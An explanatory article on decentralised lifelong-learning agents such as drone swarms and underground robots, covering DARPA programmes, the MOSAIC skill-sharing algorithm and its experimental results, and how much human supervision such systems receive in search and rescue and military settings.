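# Autonomous learning agents in military and search-and-rescue work, and human oversight of them

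## What are decentralised learning agents, and what does it mean to supervise them less?

A decentralised learning agent is a robot or program that keeps learning after its owners put it to work and passes what it learns directly to other machines, without a central server. Researchers propose networks of such agents mainly for search and rescue, military operations, industrial robotics and cyber-security. In many of these jobs, the people responsible are far away, slow to reach or outnumbered by their machines, so researchers usually propose less human supervision as well. However, most autonomous machines in the field today can act without a person but do not learn without one.

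### A team of drones in a valley

Suppose a rescue service sends eight drones into a mountain valley to look for hikers lost in a storm. Each drone is an agent, a robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action based on what it senses. Mathematically, a policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a that the drone can take in state s. The state includes the drone's position, battery level and camera image, and the actions include climbing, turning and hovering over a warm spot.

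In reinforcement learning, the drone learns its policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. The engineers might award 100 points for finding a person, and deduct one point for each minute of flight and 500 for a crash. The drone then flies thousands of practice searches, most of them in simulation, while a learning algorithm makes actions that led to a high total more likely. The engineers don't have to specify how to search a valley, but the drone learns the behaviour that the score rewards, which may differ from what they intended.

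Suppose that all this practice took place over summer forest, but the upper valley is under snow. DARPA (2017), the US military's research agency, described the machine-learning systems of the time as "stymied" by any situation that their programming or training data had not covered. Simply training the drone on snow may not solve the problem, because the new training can overwrite the numbers in the model that held the old skill, leaving the drone unable to search a forest. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

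Lifelong learning is meant to avoid this by letting a machine learn new tasks one after another while in use without losing earlier ones. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) lists three families of methods: replay (mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new training), regularisation (penalising changes to the parts of the model that old tasks rely on) and parameter isolation (reserving separate parts of the model for separate tasks). These methods generally need extra memory or computing power, which the drone may have to supply in flight.

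### Where the learning happens

If the drones carry a frozen model, which doesn't change during use, a drone that misses a hiker in the snow on Monday will miss a hiker in the same conditions on Tuesday. But the drones will still be running exactly the model that the engineers tested.

The conventional remedy is central retraining. The crew brings the recordings home, and engineers add them to the training data, train a new model, test it and load it onto all eight drones. DARPA complained in *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) that this means taking the system offline for "a long and arduous process". But central retraining does give somebody a chance to check each new version before it flies.

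Federated learning moves the training onto the drones. Each drone computes an update to its model from its own data and sends only that update to a server, which combines the updates (most simply by averaging them) and sends back one improved model. This saves bandwidth and keeps the raw data private. But learning stops if the server fails, and a drone flying over snow usually ends up with the same model as one flying over forest, a compromise between what each has learned.

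In decentralised learning, devices share what they learn directly with one another, so they don't depend on a central server that could be lost. For example, if drone 3 has learned to search snow and drone 5 is approaching the snowline, drone 3 can send it the skill by radio, as data, model parameters or part of a model. *Node Learning* (2026) defines decentralised learning as continual learning that takes place in individual devices and spreads through "opportunistic interaction", which may involve one peer, a small cluster or a temporary group. The devices may have different goals. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of low-power learning methods, describes a drone swarm whose members pass models to one another to improve their decisions in real time.

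Agents can share what they learn without the system being decentralised. In *OpenKAGE* (November 2026), several agents explore separately and write notes on what they learn, but every few days a single program merges the notes into one shared graph.

Full decentralisation is still rare. The summary of CollEdge, a research fellowship listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, starts from the premise that most learning on edge devices still depends on a central server. Edge devices are computers on or near the machine, with limited power, memory and bandwidth. In August 2026, *Edge-Native Embodied Intelligence for Action-Aware Wireless Edge Networks* (2026) still listed lifelong learning from the experience of mobile agents under "future directions".

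### Two questions about any machine

Whether an agent acts without a person is independent of whether it changes without one. A drone with a frozen model may fly a whole search by itself without learning anything. Another drone may wait for a pilot's approval before every move while its image recogniser updates itself overnight from neighbouring drones. Even a perfectly attentive pilot can then be supervising a drone whose recogniser has changed since the day before.

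The word "supervision" is also confusing because in machine learning it often means labelled examples, such as pictures marked "hiker" or "rock". Tarale et al. (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning*, found that an agent that learns from its peers can outperform a lone lifelong learner even when the lone learner has labels. This is good evidence that sharing reduces the need for labelling, but it has no bearing on whether people should stop monitoring the agents.

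### Where the proposal came from

Two programmes of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lie behind the current proposal. The first, Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), began in 2017, supported 30 research groups and has since ended. Its goal, according to DARPA's *L2M* page, was systems that "learn continuously during execution", keep their old skills, apply them to new situations and remain "subject to safety limits". In an early result, a University of Southern California team built a robotic limb with animal-like tendons. It learned a walking task after five minutes of random movement and could recover when something disturbed its balance. Other groups worked on autonomous driving, real-time strategy and drone simulation. According to *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022), the systems were so varied that the programme's evaluators had trouble working out how to measure them.

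L2M was mostly about single learners. The second programme, Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), was about groups. It opened on June 28, 2021 with DARPA's notice *Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL)* (2021). Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021) gives the details. DARPA wanted projects that start with many identical agents and send them into different situations, where they diverge as they learn and share their lessons with the rest. Each agent is rewarded for its own tasks, which distinguishes ShELL from schemes that split one large training job among many computers. Applicants had to work out what knowledge to share or ignore, when and how to share it, and where to find the computing power.

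A ShELL project could receive up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and up to $700,000 for a year of proof-of-concept work. This funding was for testing whether an idea works, so the programme is not evidence that the US military fields such agents.

The fullest statement of the idea is a paper by Soltoggio and 29 co-authors, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2024 with DARPA funding. Soltoggio and colleagues imagine a collective in which each unit learns throughout its lifetime, requests knowledge when it needs it and sends knowledge when others ask, all without a central authority. They compare the collective's performance and speed with those of a single agent. If Pₙ(t) is the performance of n agents after time t, and Tₙ(p) is the time they need to reach performance p, then the gain in performance is Pₙ(t)/P₁(t) and the gain in speed is T₁(p)/Tₙ(p). Eight drones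 might gain more or less than eightfold. Their lead in performance may also shrink once they have learned everything in the valley, because a lone drone can slowly catch up.

The paper is a Perspective that surveys earlier work and makes an argument. Its learning curves are for "fictional agents" and summarise trends from earlier experiments, so they illustrate what the authors hope for and are not measurements of a working collective.

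### Which jobs suit such agents

Soltoggio and colleagues give four marks of a suitable application, and the valley has all of them:

1. Data arrive in different places and at different times, and their character shifts. There is forest below, snow above and fog by the afternoon.
2. The machines must respond quickly when conditions change. A hiker in the cold cannot wait for headquarters to train a new model.
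3. Local policies are necessary or at least desirable, since the best way to search a gorge is a poor way to search a meadow.
4. The learning may have to run on devices with tight limits on size, weight and power, perhaps in remote places with poor communication. The authors expect this mark in only some applications.

None of the four is about how much harm a mistake could do. A swarm looking for hikers and a swarm looking for people to attack could score the same, so the list can help identify where shared learning would be useful but not where it would be acceptable.

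The paper describes four fields in more detail. The first is "active sensing", in which many agents coordinate to gather information about an area. The paper mentions search and rescue and military reconnaissance here, in a single sentence. It suggests that a large swarm of expendable machines could jointly build a neural-network model of the terrain and carry on when some of them fail. The second field is space exploration. The third is medicine, where agents could bring specialised knowledge to the individual patient. The fourth is cyber-security, where a device that met a new attack would find a defence and pass it to all the others. The paper also warns that a collective could spread errors and harmful skills just as quickly.

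In TNW's *Scientists think ‘collective AI’ will resemble Star Trek’s Borg* (2024), Soltoggio argued for combining lifelong learning with knowledge sharing, saying that robots will not improve without the first and that "without knowledge sharing, learning may take too long." This is plausible for the valley, where eight drones have a few hours and no drone has time to discover every hazard for itself.

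### Why people supervise less

The simplest reason for supervising agents less is a lost connection, as when an enemy jams the radio signal or a ridge blocks it. DIRECT, another EU-funded project on CORDIS, is developing distributed learning for robot fleets in disaster zones, where satellite positioning may fail and communications are poor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), weapons that find and attack targets on their own are attractive in war because they could operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications. Engineers still decide what a machine does when it loses its link. The original 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not pick new targets when communications fail. Engineers can also build a drone that climbs until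 it finds a signal.

Distance can force people to supervise agents less closely. A radio signal takes between 6 and 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock in real time. Low bandwidth also limits supervision, though less severely. If a link cannot carry live video from eight drones, the operator sees only summaries that the drones have filtered.

Speed is another reason given for supervising these agents less. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, who told senators in 2020 that the military had to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" to decide "at the speed of relevance". Four years later Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that people could go on approving each decision an autonomous system makes: "I don't think that's possible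 anymore." But Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 saw danger in this pressure for speed, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

Finally, there may be more machines than people to supervise them. Autonomy can remove the need for one pilot per drone, and this saving in staff is a large part of its appeal. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) lists lower manpower among the reasons that militaries value autonomous weapons, along with faster response and less risk to their own soldiers. But staffing is a budget decision, since a rescue service could hire a second pilot, and the physical limits on controlling machines on Mars don't justify it.

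### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about autonomy describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts.

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each critical action before it happens. The Congressional Research Service puts "fire and forget" missiles in this category because they steer themselves only towards a target that an operator has selected.

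With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, when too many missiles approach a crewed ship too fast for an operator to approve each shot, the ship's defensive system shoots them down by itself, and the operator can halt it.

When a human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. Israel's Harpy, a munition that patrols an area and attacks the enemy radars it detects, is a common example because the last human decision is to launch it. But its manufacturer maintains that a person is always in the loop when the weapon acquires a target.

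That disagreement is typical. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses adaptive cruise control to show why. A driver who steers and sets the speed is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but only on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli would drop the terms and ask how far people keep control of the whole system. The official categories are also subject to change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that.

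The three terms remain useful as long as they describe a situation rather than a product. A pilot who watches all eight drones and can recall any of them is on the loop. When drone 3 flies behind the ridge and loses its signal, the pilot is out of the loop for that drone, although nobody has altered its software. Similarly, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter.

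All three positions concern what the machine does, not how it changes. Directive 3000.09 separately requires a weapon to be tested and evaluated again if machine learning alters its operating state. That is manageable for a model that engineers retrain once a year, but eight drones that share what they learn every hour would need a new test every hour.

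## How do agents share what they learn without a central controller?

Drone 3 can pass its snow-searching skill to drone 5 without a server only if the drones have some rule for what to send and when, and drone 5 can fit the skill into a policy that already works in the forest. Researchers have built systems that do all of this in simulation, but on physical robots they have mostly tested one part at a time.

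### What one drone can send another

Drone 3 could send raw data, such as labelled images or records of the states it encountered, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Any drone that reads the same format can train on this data, whatever model it uses. But images need a lot of bandwidth, each one carries little information, and the recipient gets everything the camera recorded.

Alternatively, drone 3 can learn from the data first and send its model's parameters, which condense many examples into one set of numbers. The parameters only help a drone with a compatible model. Drone 3 could also send part of the model, such as a module that handles snow, or a short symbolic message such as "search below the ridges first". Soltoggio and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a device has less to transmit the more it learns beforehand.

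*Distributed Continual Learning* (Le, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) adds that each option makes different demands on the receiver. The table combines the two comparisons.

| What the drone sends | Bandwidth | Computation before sending | Privacy | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | High, especially for images | Little | Poor, since peers see the recordings | The same data format |
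| Whole model | Usually lower than for data | Training | Better, since the recordings stay on the drone | The same architecture and similar tasks |
| Part of a model | Low | Training a reusable part | Better, for the same reason | A model that can use the part |
| Symbols | Very low | Turning experience into concepts | Depends on the content | A common language |

Le and colleagues also measured how well the first three options work. Their agents learned a series of image-classification tasks and exchanged either data, whole models or modules. To share data, an agent picked the images it found hardest and asked its neighbours for similar ones. To share whole models, agents averaged their parameters, as in federated learning but without the server.

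On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the image collections, agents built from modules reached 70.0% accuracy when they learned alone, 71.0% when they averaged whole models, 71.9% when they exchanged data and 76.8% when they exchanged modules. On handwritten digits, agents that exchanged data ended with slightly higher accuracy than those that exchanged modules (94.6% against 94.1%), but those that exchanged modules learned faster at the start. For each number transmitted, exchanging modules improved accuracy about seven times as much as the next most efficient method.

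Averaging did worst when the agents' tasks had little in common. In a test that mixed digits, Japanese characters and clothing, agents with ordinary networks ended at 86.6% whether they averaged their models or worked alone, but averaging slowed them down.

The experiment also suggests that removing the server reduces performance little, if at all. Agents connected in a ring or a tree did about as well as agents connected through a server, and with ordinary networks the agents using a server did worst of the three groups. All three groups did worse than agents that could each communicate with every other agent.

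### When to send it

A drone can broadcast a new skill as soon as it has learned it, or wait until another drone requests it. Broadcasting spreads knowledge quickly, but the sender must judge what is worth sending, and a large group can flood the network with information its members already have. Sharing on request saves bandwidth, but the requesting drone has to describe what it needs, and it may never request something useful. A warning about a dangerous downdraught is probably better broadcast, because a drone that has never encountered one would have no reason to request it.

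Soltoggio and colleagues want either kind of exchange to be asynchronous, so that each device communicates at its own pace and can join or leave at any time. *OpenKAGE* instead keeps its agents in step. They act during the day and reflect at night, and none may start the next day until all have finished. Every agent then starts the day with complete, up-to-date shared knowledge, but in the valley one drone lost behind a ridge could hold up the other seven.

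*Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which agents request skills from each other on demand. An agent that starts a task sends all the others the task's label and its score. Agents that have done at least 10% better on that task reply with their scores, and the first agent requests the skill from the one with the highest score. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of agents. If every drone queries every other once, eight drones send 56 queries and 80 drones send 6,320. But queries are tiny, and the number of skill transfers, which are the large messages, grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

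The system also worked well with bad connections. In a simulation with 12 agents and 16 tasks, Nath and colleagues cancelled queries at random. When the average number of queries per agent fell by 95%, from about 2,706 to 136, the number of skills each agent received fell by only 44%, from 28.4 to 15.9. An agent whose query was cancelled kept learning and tried again later. This is encouraging for the valley, although random cancellations are easier to deal with than a ridge that blocks the same drone for an hour.

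### MOSAIC, step by step

The 2023 system could find a skill only if something outside it had already labelled every task. A drone over unfamiliar ground has no such labels. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with an algorithm called MOSAIC (Modular Sharing and Composition in Collective Learning).

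**The common network.** Every agent starts with an identical neural network, the backbone, whose weights are random and never change. An agent learns which of the backbone's connections to use. It keeps a score φ for each connection and turns the scores into a binary mask:

g(φ) = 1 if φ > 0, and 0 otherwise

weight in use = backbone weight × g(φ)

For example, if four connections have weights of 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent's scores for them are 1.2, −0.4, 0.1 and −2.0, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0. The agent then uses weights of 0.8, 0, 0.5 and 0. Training changes the scores but not the weights.

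Because each task has its own mask, learning to search snow cannot overwrite the mask for forest. A binary mask also takes up 1/32 as much space as the 32-bit weights it applies to. A backbone with a million weights takes up 4 megabytes, and its mask takes up 125 kilobytes. The 2023 system did not save this space, because its agents sent the full scores so that the receiver could go on training them.

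To find peers with similar tasks, an agent summarises its recent experience in a "fingerprint". It treats each of 128 records, made up of a state, an action and a reward, as a point x. It then compares these points with 50 random reference points y, which are the same for every agent.

The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one collection of points into another. Imagine a pile of sand at each of the 128 points and a hole at each of the 50 reference points. If γ(t,m) is the amount of sand that goes from point t to hole m, the agent chooses the amounts that minimise

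Σₜ Σₘ γ(t,m) × ‖xₜ − yₘ‖²

Each point must send out 1/128 of the sand, and each hole must receive 1/50. The fingerprint v then has one entry for each hole, a weighted sum of the experiences that went there:

vₘ = Σₜ γ(t,m) xₜ

Since every agent uses the same holes, any two agents can compare their fingerprints entry by entry, without a central computer to align them.

At regular intervals, the agent queries every known peer by sending its fingerprint, current score and network address. Each peer replies with its own fingerprint and score and an identifier for its mask, but doesn't send the mask itself at this stage.

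**The filters.** The agent requests a mask from a peer only if the peer passes two tests. Their fingerprints must be similar, which the agent measures by the cosine of the angle between them:

(vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖) > 0.5

The peer must also have a higher score, rⱼ > rᵢ. This condition helps prevent misleading matches early in training, when two failing agents can have similar fingerprints even though their tasks are quite different.

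**The mix.** The agent then combines its own scores with those in the K masks it has received and applies the threshold to the result:

combined mask = g(β₀φ₀ + β₁φ₁ + … + β_Kφ_K)

Here φ₀ is the agent's own mask, and the β values are weights that add up to 1. Their starting values depend on how well the agent is already doing. If r is its score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

own weight = 0.5 + 0.5r

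weight of each peer's mask = 0.5(1 − r)/K

An agent that scores 0.2 and receives four masks gives its own mask a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and each of the others a weight of 0.5 × 0.8/4 = 0.1. Suppose its own score for a connection is −0.1, so it doesn't use that connection, and its peers' scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The combined score is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.04, which is positive, so the connection switches on. An agent that scored 0.9 would give its own mask a weight of 0.95, so its peers would have little influence on it.

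These are only starting values. As the agent keeps practising its task, training adjusts the weights and the agent's own mask but not the borrowed masks. Before the next batch arrives, the agent merges everything into a single mask, which keeps its memory use constant.

Nath and colleagues see an advantage in people being able to trace a combined policy to its sources. This would help an investigator find out where a drone had learned an unwanted behavior. But after several rounds of merging, the mask alone no longer shows which agent contributed what, so the drone would have to keep a log of the masks and weights it had used.

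### What the experiments found

The researchers tested MOSAIC on three sets of simulated puzzles, giving each agent one task and repeating each task five times. They compared the agents with identical ones that could not communicate. The returns in the table are totals across all the tasks in a set.

| Puzzles | Tasks | Return with sharing | Return without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sequences | 28 | 26.0 | 9.6 |
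| MiniHack | 14 | 9.04 | 3.96 |
| MiniGrid | 14 | 11.67 | 10.78 |

In the image-sequence puzzles, the agent moves through a branching tree in which each junction is an image, and it gets a reward only at the right endpoint. There are four unrelated groups of images, each with seven trees of increasing depth. In the deepest trees, the chance of a reward can be as low as about 1 in 130 million, so an agent that starts by guessing almost never gets feedback.

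On average, agents that shared failed on 2 of the 28 tasks, compared with 18 for isolated agents. The isolated agents mastered only the two shallowest levels and part of the third. With sharing, agents on shallow trees learned first and passed on masks that gave agents on deeper trees a useful start, a progression from easy to hard that nobody had programmed.

The result is striking, but the benchmark is unusually favourable to sharing because each hard task has easier versions that other agents are already solving. A drone in a dangerous gorge may have no peer in a slightly easier gorge to learn from.

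In MiniHack, agents had to find their way through a series of rooms whose layout changed with every attempt. Their return more than doubled when they shared what they learned. They also needed 25% less practice to bring their total return up to zero, the point at which rewards offset collision penalties.

In MiniGrid, where agents crossed a grid while avoiding walls or lava, the benefit was much smaller, and sharing raised the final return by only 8%. Sharing didn't help early in training. Isolated agents reached half of the maximum return after 87 rounds, and sharing agents after 90. Later, sharing agents reached three quarters of the maximum after 119 rounds, compared with 291 for isolated agents.

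Nath and colleagues also used MiniGrid to compare MOSAIC with four methods that train a shared model on all the tasks at once. The best of these scored 8.83. MOSAIC beat it easily, but so did the isolated agents, which scored 10.78. So most of MOSAIC's lead over the shared models came from giving each task its own policy, and only a small part from communication.

### Which parts matter

The researchers then removed parts of MOSAIC one at a time and reran the image-sequence puzzles. Without the similarity filter, the return fell from 26.0 to 20.1, still about twice what isolated agents achieved, so even fairly indiscriminate borrowing helped. Without the filter on scores, agents reached almost the same return as the full system (25.6) but took 71 rounds instead of 37 to reach half the maximum.

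When the researchers replaced the starting weights with a fixed split, half for the agent's own mask and half for the others, the final return was again similar. But each time the agents communicated, performance dropped sharply before recovering. This hardly matters in a simulated puzzle, but a drone that flies badly for a few minutes after each exchange could crash. The final return would not reveal these drops, so tests of such a system should also measure performance just after an update.

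In the main image-sequence experiment, agents communicated every 10 rounds, the interval that worked best. They did worse when they communicated every round, because new masks arrived before they had adapted the previous ones to their own tasks. They also did worse when they communicated every 25 or 40 rounds, because they missed opportunities to learn from one another. Nath and colleagues found the best interval by trial and error, and another job would probably need a different one.

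The similarity threshold of 0.5 may not carry over to other jobs either. It worked in the image-sequence puzzles because fingerprints had an average similarity of about 0.85 within groups and about 0.40 between groups. Matches were less predictable in MiniGrid, where each map with walls had a twin with the same layout but with lava. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the twins generally weren't each other's closest matches, and agents often borrowed from whichever agent had solved an easy task early. A supervisor who guessed from the terrain which drone would learn from which could easily be wrong.

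### From puzzles to a valley

All of these results come from simulated puzzles in which each agent learned one task and all agents had identical backbones. MOSAIC borrows its masks from lifelong learning, but the experiments did not test lifelong learning. Nath and colleagues propose, but did not run, a version that would also draw on the agent's own past skills. The current mask would get 1/3 + 2r/3 of the starting weight, the agent's old masks would together get (1 − r)/3, and its peers' masks would together get the same.

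Their 2023 system did learn tasks in sequence and remember them, but it relied on task labels. In its 16-task experiment, the early lead of groups of 4 or 12 agents over a lone agent was roughly proportional to the number of agents. The other system works without labels but has only been tested on one task per agent. A drone that flies from forest to snow to fog would need to remember a series of tasks without relying on labels.

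The identical backbone is also a serious restriction, because a rescue service could not simply add a newer drone with a different network to the group. MOSAIC also compares raw rewards, which makes sense only if all the agents score their work in the same way. A drone over an easy meadow could score higher than one in a gorge without having learned anything useful about gorges.

Each MiniHack agent trained for 2,048,000 steps, which would take a drone making ten decisions a second about 57 hours of flight. The experiments ran on powerful servers and a desktop computer, not on edge devices.

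### Other ways to share

Decentralised lifelong learning predates the use of masks. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (2017), each agent kept a base of reusable knowledge, shared it with its neighbours and adjusted it until they agreed. According to Le and colleagues, this method works only with simple models and assumes that neighbours need similar knowledge.

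Many newer systems also limit communication to neighbours. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) describes agents that learn from their own experience, exchange summaries of it with a few nearby agents, and combine the summaries before the next round. This avoids the heavy message traffic of asking every agent, but a new skill may take several rounds to spread across the network.

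Tarale et al. let agents ask for answers instead of skills. When an agent cannot confidently identify an image, it asks its peers what the image shows. Peers reply only if they are confident, and the agent learns from the replies it accepts. The agents don't need to exchange parameters, but the peers must see the image, which is a disadvantage if privacy matters.

The hard part for an agent learning from its peers is deciding which answers to trust. In a test on the CIFAR-100 image dataset with one learner and 19 imperfect peers, only 55.2% of the confident replies were correct. Adding a filter raised the share of correct answers to 83.9%. The filter favours the answer whose supporters are most confident on average, and rejects an answer if any peer that has stored examples of that category disagrees.

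The learner reached 31.3% accuracy, slightly above the 29.2% of a lone learner with correct labels. This lead is surprising because one in six of the learner's lessons was wrong. Tarale et al. suggest that wrong answers often named a similar category, which gave the learner a head start when that category came up later. But both accuracies are low, so the result does not show that such a system is ready to identify hikers. The agent also asked for less help as it learned, so communication fell over time, which is a more useful finding in practice.

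### Tests on physical robots

One of the simplest methods is for an agent to copy a peer that seems to be doing better. In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021), a swarm of small robots used this method to learn to gather in the light. Whenever a robot received settings from such a peer, it replaced all of its own with them. This is decentralised learning of a policy on real machines, but the policy was tiny. It set how much light triggered a change in the robot's behaviour. Copying everything would be riskier for a drone with several skills, since it would lose anything it had learned that the other drone had not.

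When robots share what they learn with nearby robots, their movements also determine what they learn. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) makes this point about simplified microrobots, and it applies to the valley too. Two drones searching opposite slopes might never come close enough to share what they have learned, though they may have the most to learn from each other.

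*RAMEN* (Zhao, 2025) comes closer to the communication problems of a rescue. Small wheeled robots each explored half of a scene and built a neural-network map of it, exchanging information only once every 30 seconds. Each ended up with a map of the whole scene. When combining the maps, the method gives less influence to parameters that a robot is unsure about, so a robot that has never seen a corner doesn't spoil the map of one that has. However, the robots learned and shared a map of their surroundings rather than a policy for how to act.

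The largest recent tests of robots that learn from one another are centralised. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their experience, and their success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The result is strong evidence that shared experience can improve physical robots. However, the system used the cloud both to train the policy and to compute the robots' actions, so it would be poorly suited to a valley without a reliable signal.

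*USER* (2026) describes four robot arms at two sites 3 kilometres apart that learned to insert pegs. All four reached a 100% success rate in about 43 minutes. They ran within a single common system and learned about as fast as a robot training alone. The test therefore shows that robots can train together at a distance, but not that doing so helped them learn faster.

Robots face further difficulties when they share what they learn directly instead of through a common system. *SwiftBot* (2026) notes that federated learning systems for robots largely assume stable connections, such as a constant link to a server, or else focus on the learning algorithm and neglect the software that coordinates the machines. It proposes a system in which any robot can take over combining updates. Sharing is harder still between robots with different bodies. For example, a robot with wheels and a robot with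 legs use different movements to turn left. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that work together, says that robots with different bodies must first align their actions, models or observations before they can share knowledge.

None of these robot tests combines everything needed in the valley, where physical machines must learn one task after another, exchange policies directly and keep working when the connection fails. CollEdge, the research fellowship listed on CORDIS, plans to combine lifelong learning with decentralised federated learning and test the result in three areas, including AI for robots and other physical machines.

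## What can autonomous robots do in search and rescue today?

Robots can now explore a mine, spot people in a forest from the air and estimate a casualty's heart rate without touching them. In the main trials, they did much of this without anyone steering them. But engineers had trained their models beforehand, and the robots shared maps and sightings, not skills. People chose where to search, checked what the robots found and decided when to stop.

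### From finding people to assessing them

A search team has to cover the ground, map it, detect people and report where they are. After a disaster with many casualties, rescuers also need triage, a quick assessment of who needs treatment first. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of robots built for all of these jobs.

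First, a drone flies over the site and uses neural networks to detect people in its images, one for colour images by day and another for thermal images by night. It calculates where each person is on the ground from its own position and the angle of its camera. If a new sighting is within 2 metres of an earlier one, the system treats them as the same person. This limits duplicates on the map, but two people lying side by side could be counted as one.

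A wheeled robot then goes to each casualty, plays instructions through a loudspeaker and records the reply. It can estimate heart rate from about 300 video frames, taken over ten seconds, by measuring slight changes in skin colour as blood pulses. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, identifies injuries and describes the person so that rescuers can recognise them. Rescuers see the results on a map on their Android devices.

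A person still tells the wheeled robot when it is in the right position to start measuring. The team trained the detectors before the robots went out, partly on images from its own earlier flights. Two of the authors, Hussing and Eaton, also worked on the experiments in which agents exchanged modules of their neural networks. Their triage robots exchange only findings, which suggests that skill sharing is still some way from use in the field.

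### Why robots underground must decide for themselves

Rock, soil and concrete weaken radio signals, and a robot in a tunnel can lose its link within a few metres of turning a corner. It can't climb to regain the signal, as a drone in a valley can. It usually has no satellite positioning either, so it must work out where it is, choose a route and avoid obstacles by itself.

Robots can extend the network by dropping small radio relays as they go, and they can carry one another's messages. In Hughes and colleagues' system, each robot stores its results and passes them on whenever it has a strong connection, so a report can hop from robot to robot until it reaches the rescuers.

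Beyond the last relay, a robot has to choose between exploring further and going back to report. Suppose it finds a survivor 10 minutes past the relay and has 30 minutes of battery left. If it turns back at once, the rescuers hear about the survivor in 10 minutes. If it first travels another 10 minutes away from the relay, they hear after 30 minutes, and the robot arrives with an empty battery. If it crashes on the way, they may never hear about the survivor.

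*CERBERUS* (2022) describes a case where software got this choice wrong. In an early round of a DARPA competition, a bug caused the software to keep commanding a four-legged robot to return home, even after its supervisor had told it to continue exploring. From about 38 minutes into the run, the supervisor had to steer more and more, and after 54 minutes gave up on autonomous exploration and set every waypoint by hand. The supervisor could do this because the robot had dropped two relays on its way in and was still within reach.

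### The Subterranean Challenge

That competition was the Subterranean Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. According to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), only robots could enter the course, and only one person per team could command them or see their data during a run. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that DARPA intended this rule to minimise human intervention.

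The rule limited how many robots a team could manage, since one supervisor had to divide their attention among them. CERBERUS's supervisor used different computers for different robots in the early rounds, but the team moved everything onto one computer for the final. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes how a rival team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave its supervisor a planning assistant and an interface inspired by video games.

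CERBERUS won the hour-long final in September 2021, but even with a skilled supervisor, its robots found only 23 of the 40 objects.

The third-placed team, MARBLE, found 18. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the team's supervisor intervened manually five times, and that seven of the 18 finds came from video that the robots sent back. Seven is a large share for a system designed around autonomy. The radio links were better than the team had expected, and with worse links it might have missed some of those seven.

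The Australian team CSIRO Data61 tested the supervisor's value more directly. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares supervised robots with fully autonomous ones over 16 missions modelled on the competition. The supervised teams found more objects and covered more ground, but the gap largely disappeared in routine conditions. This suggests that the operator mattered most when something unusual happened, which is also when a robot underground is most likely to be out of contact. During the competition itself, the team had done best with "directed autonomy", in which the robots divided up the tasks and worked by themselves while the operator set priorities.

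The robots updated their maps throughout each run, which is different from learning a new policy. CERBERUS's engineers had trained its walking policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the policy did not change while the robots were underground. Between rounds, people worked out what had gone wrong and changed the software.

### Searching forests and mountains from the air

In a forest, the main obstacle is the canopy. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021) addressed this in *An Autonomous Drone for Search and Rescue in Forests Using Airborne Optical Sectioning* by combining thermal images that a drone took from many positions. When software aligns the images on the forest floor, a warm body there stays sharp, while the leaves above it blur because they appear in a different place in each image.

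The drone processed the images on board and found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments. On fixed flight paths, it found 30 of 34. In the remaining experiments, it could change its route to take a second look at anything that might be a person, and it found all eight. The second look is a sensible idea, but eight people are too few to show how much it helps. At the fixed-path rate of 88%, the drone would still find all eight about 37% of the time.

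The drone chose where to look again without human input, but it used a detector that its designers had trained in advance. Humans chose the search areas, and they could tell that the drone had missed four people only because they already knew how many were hiding there.

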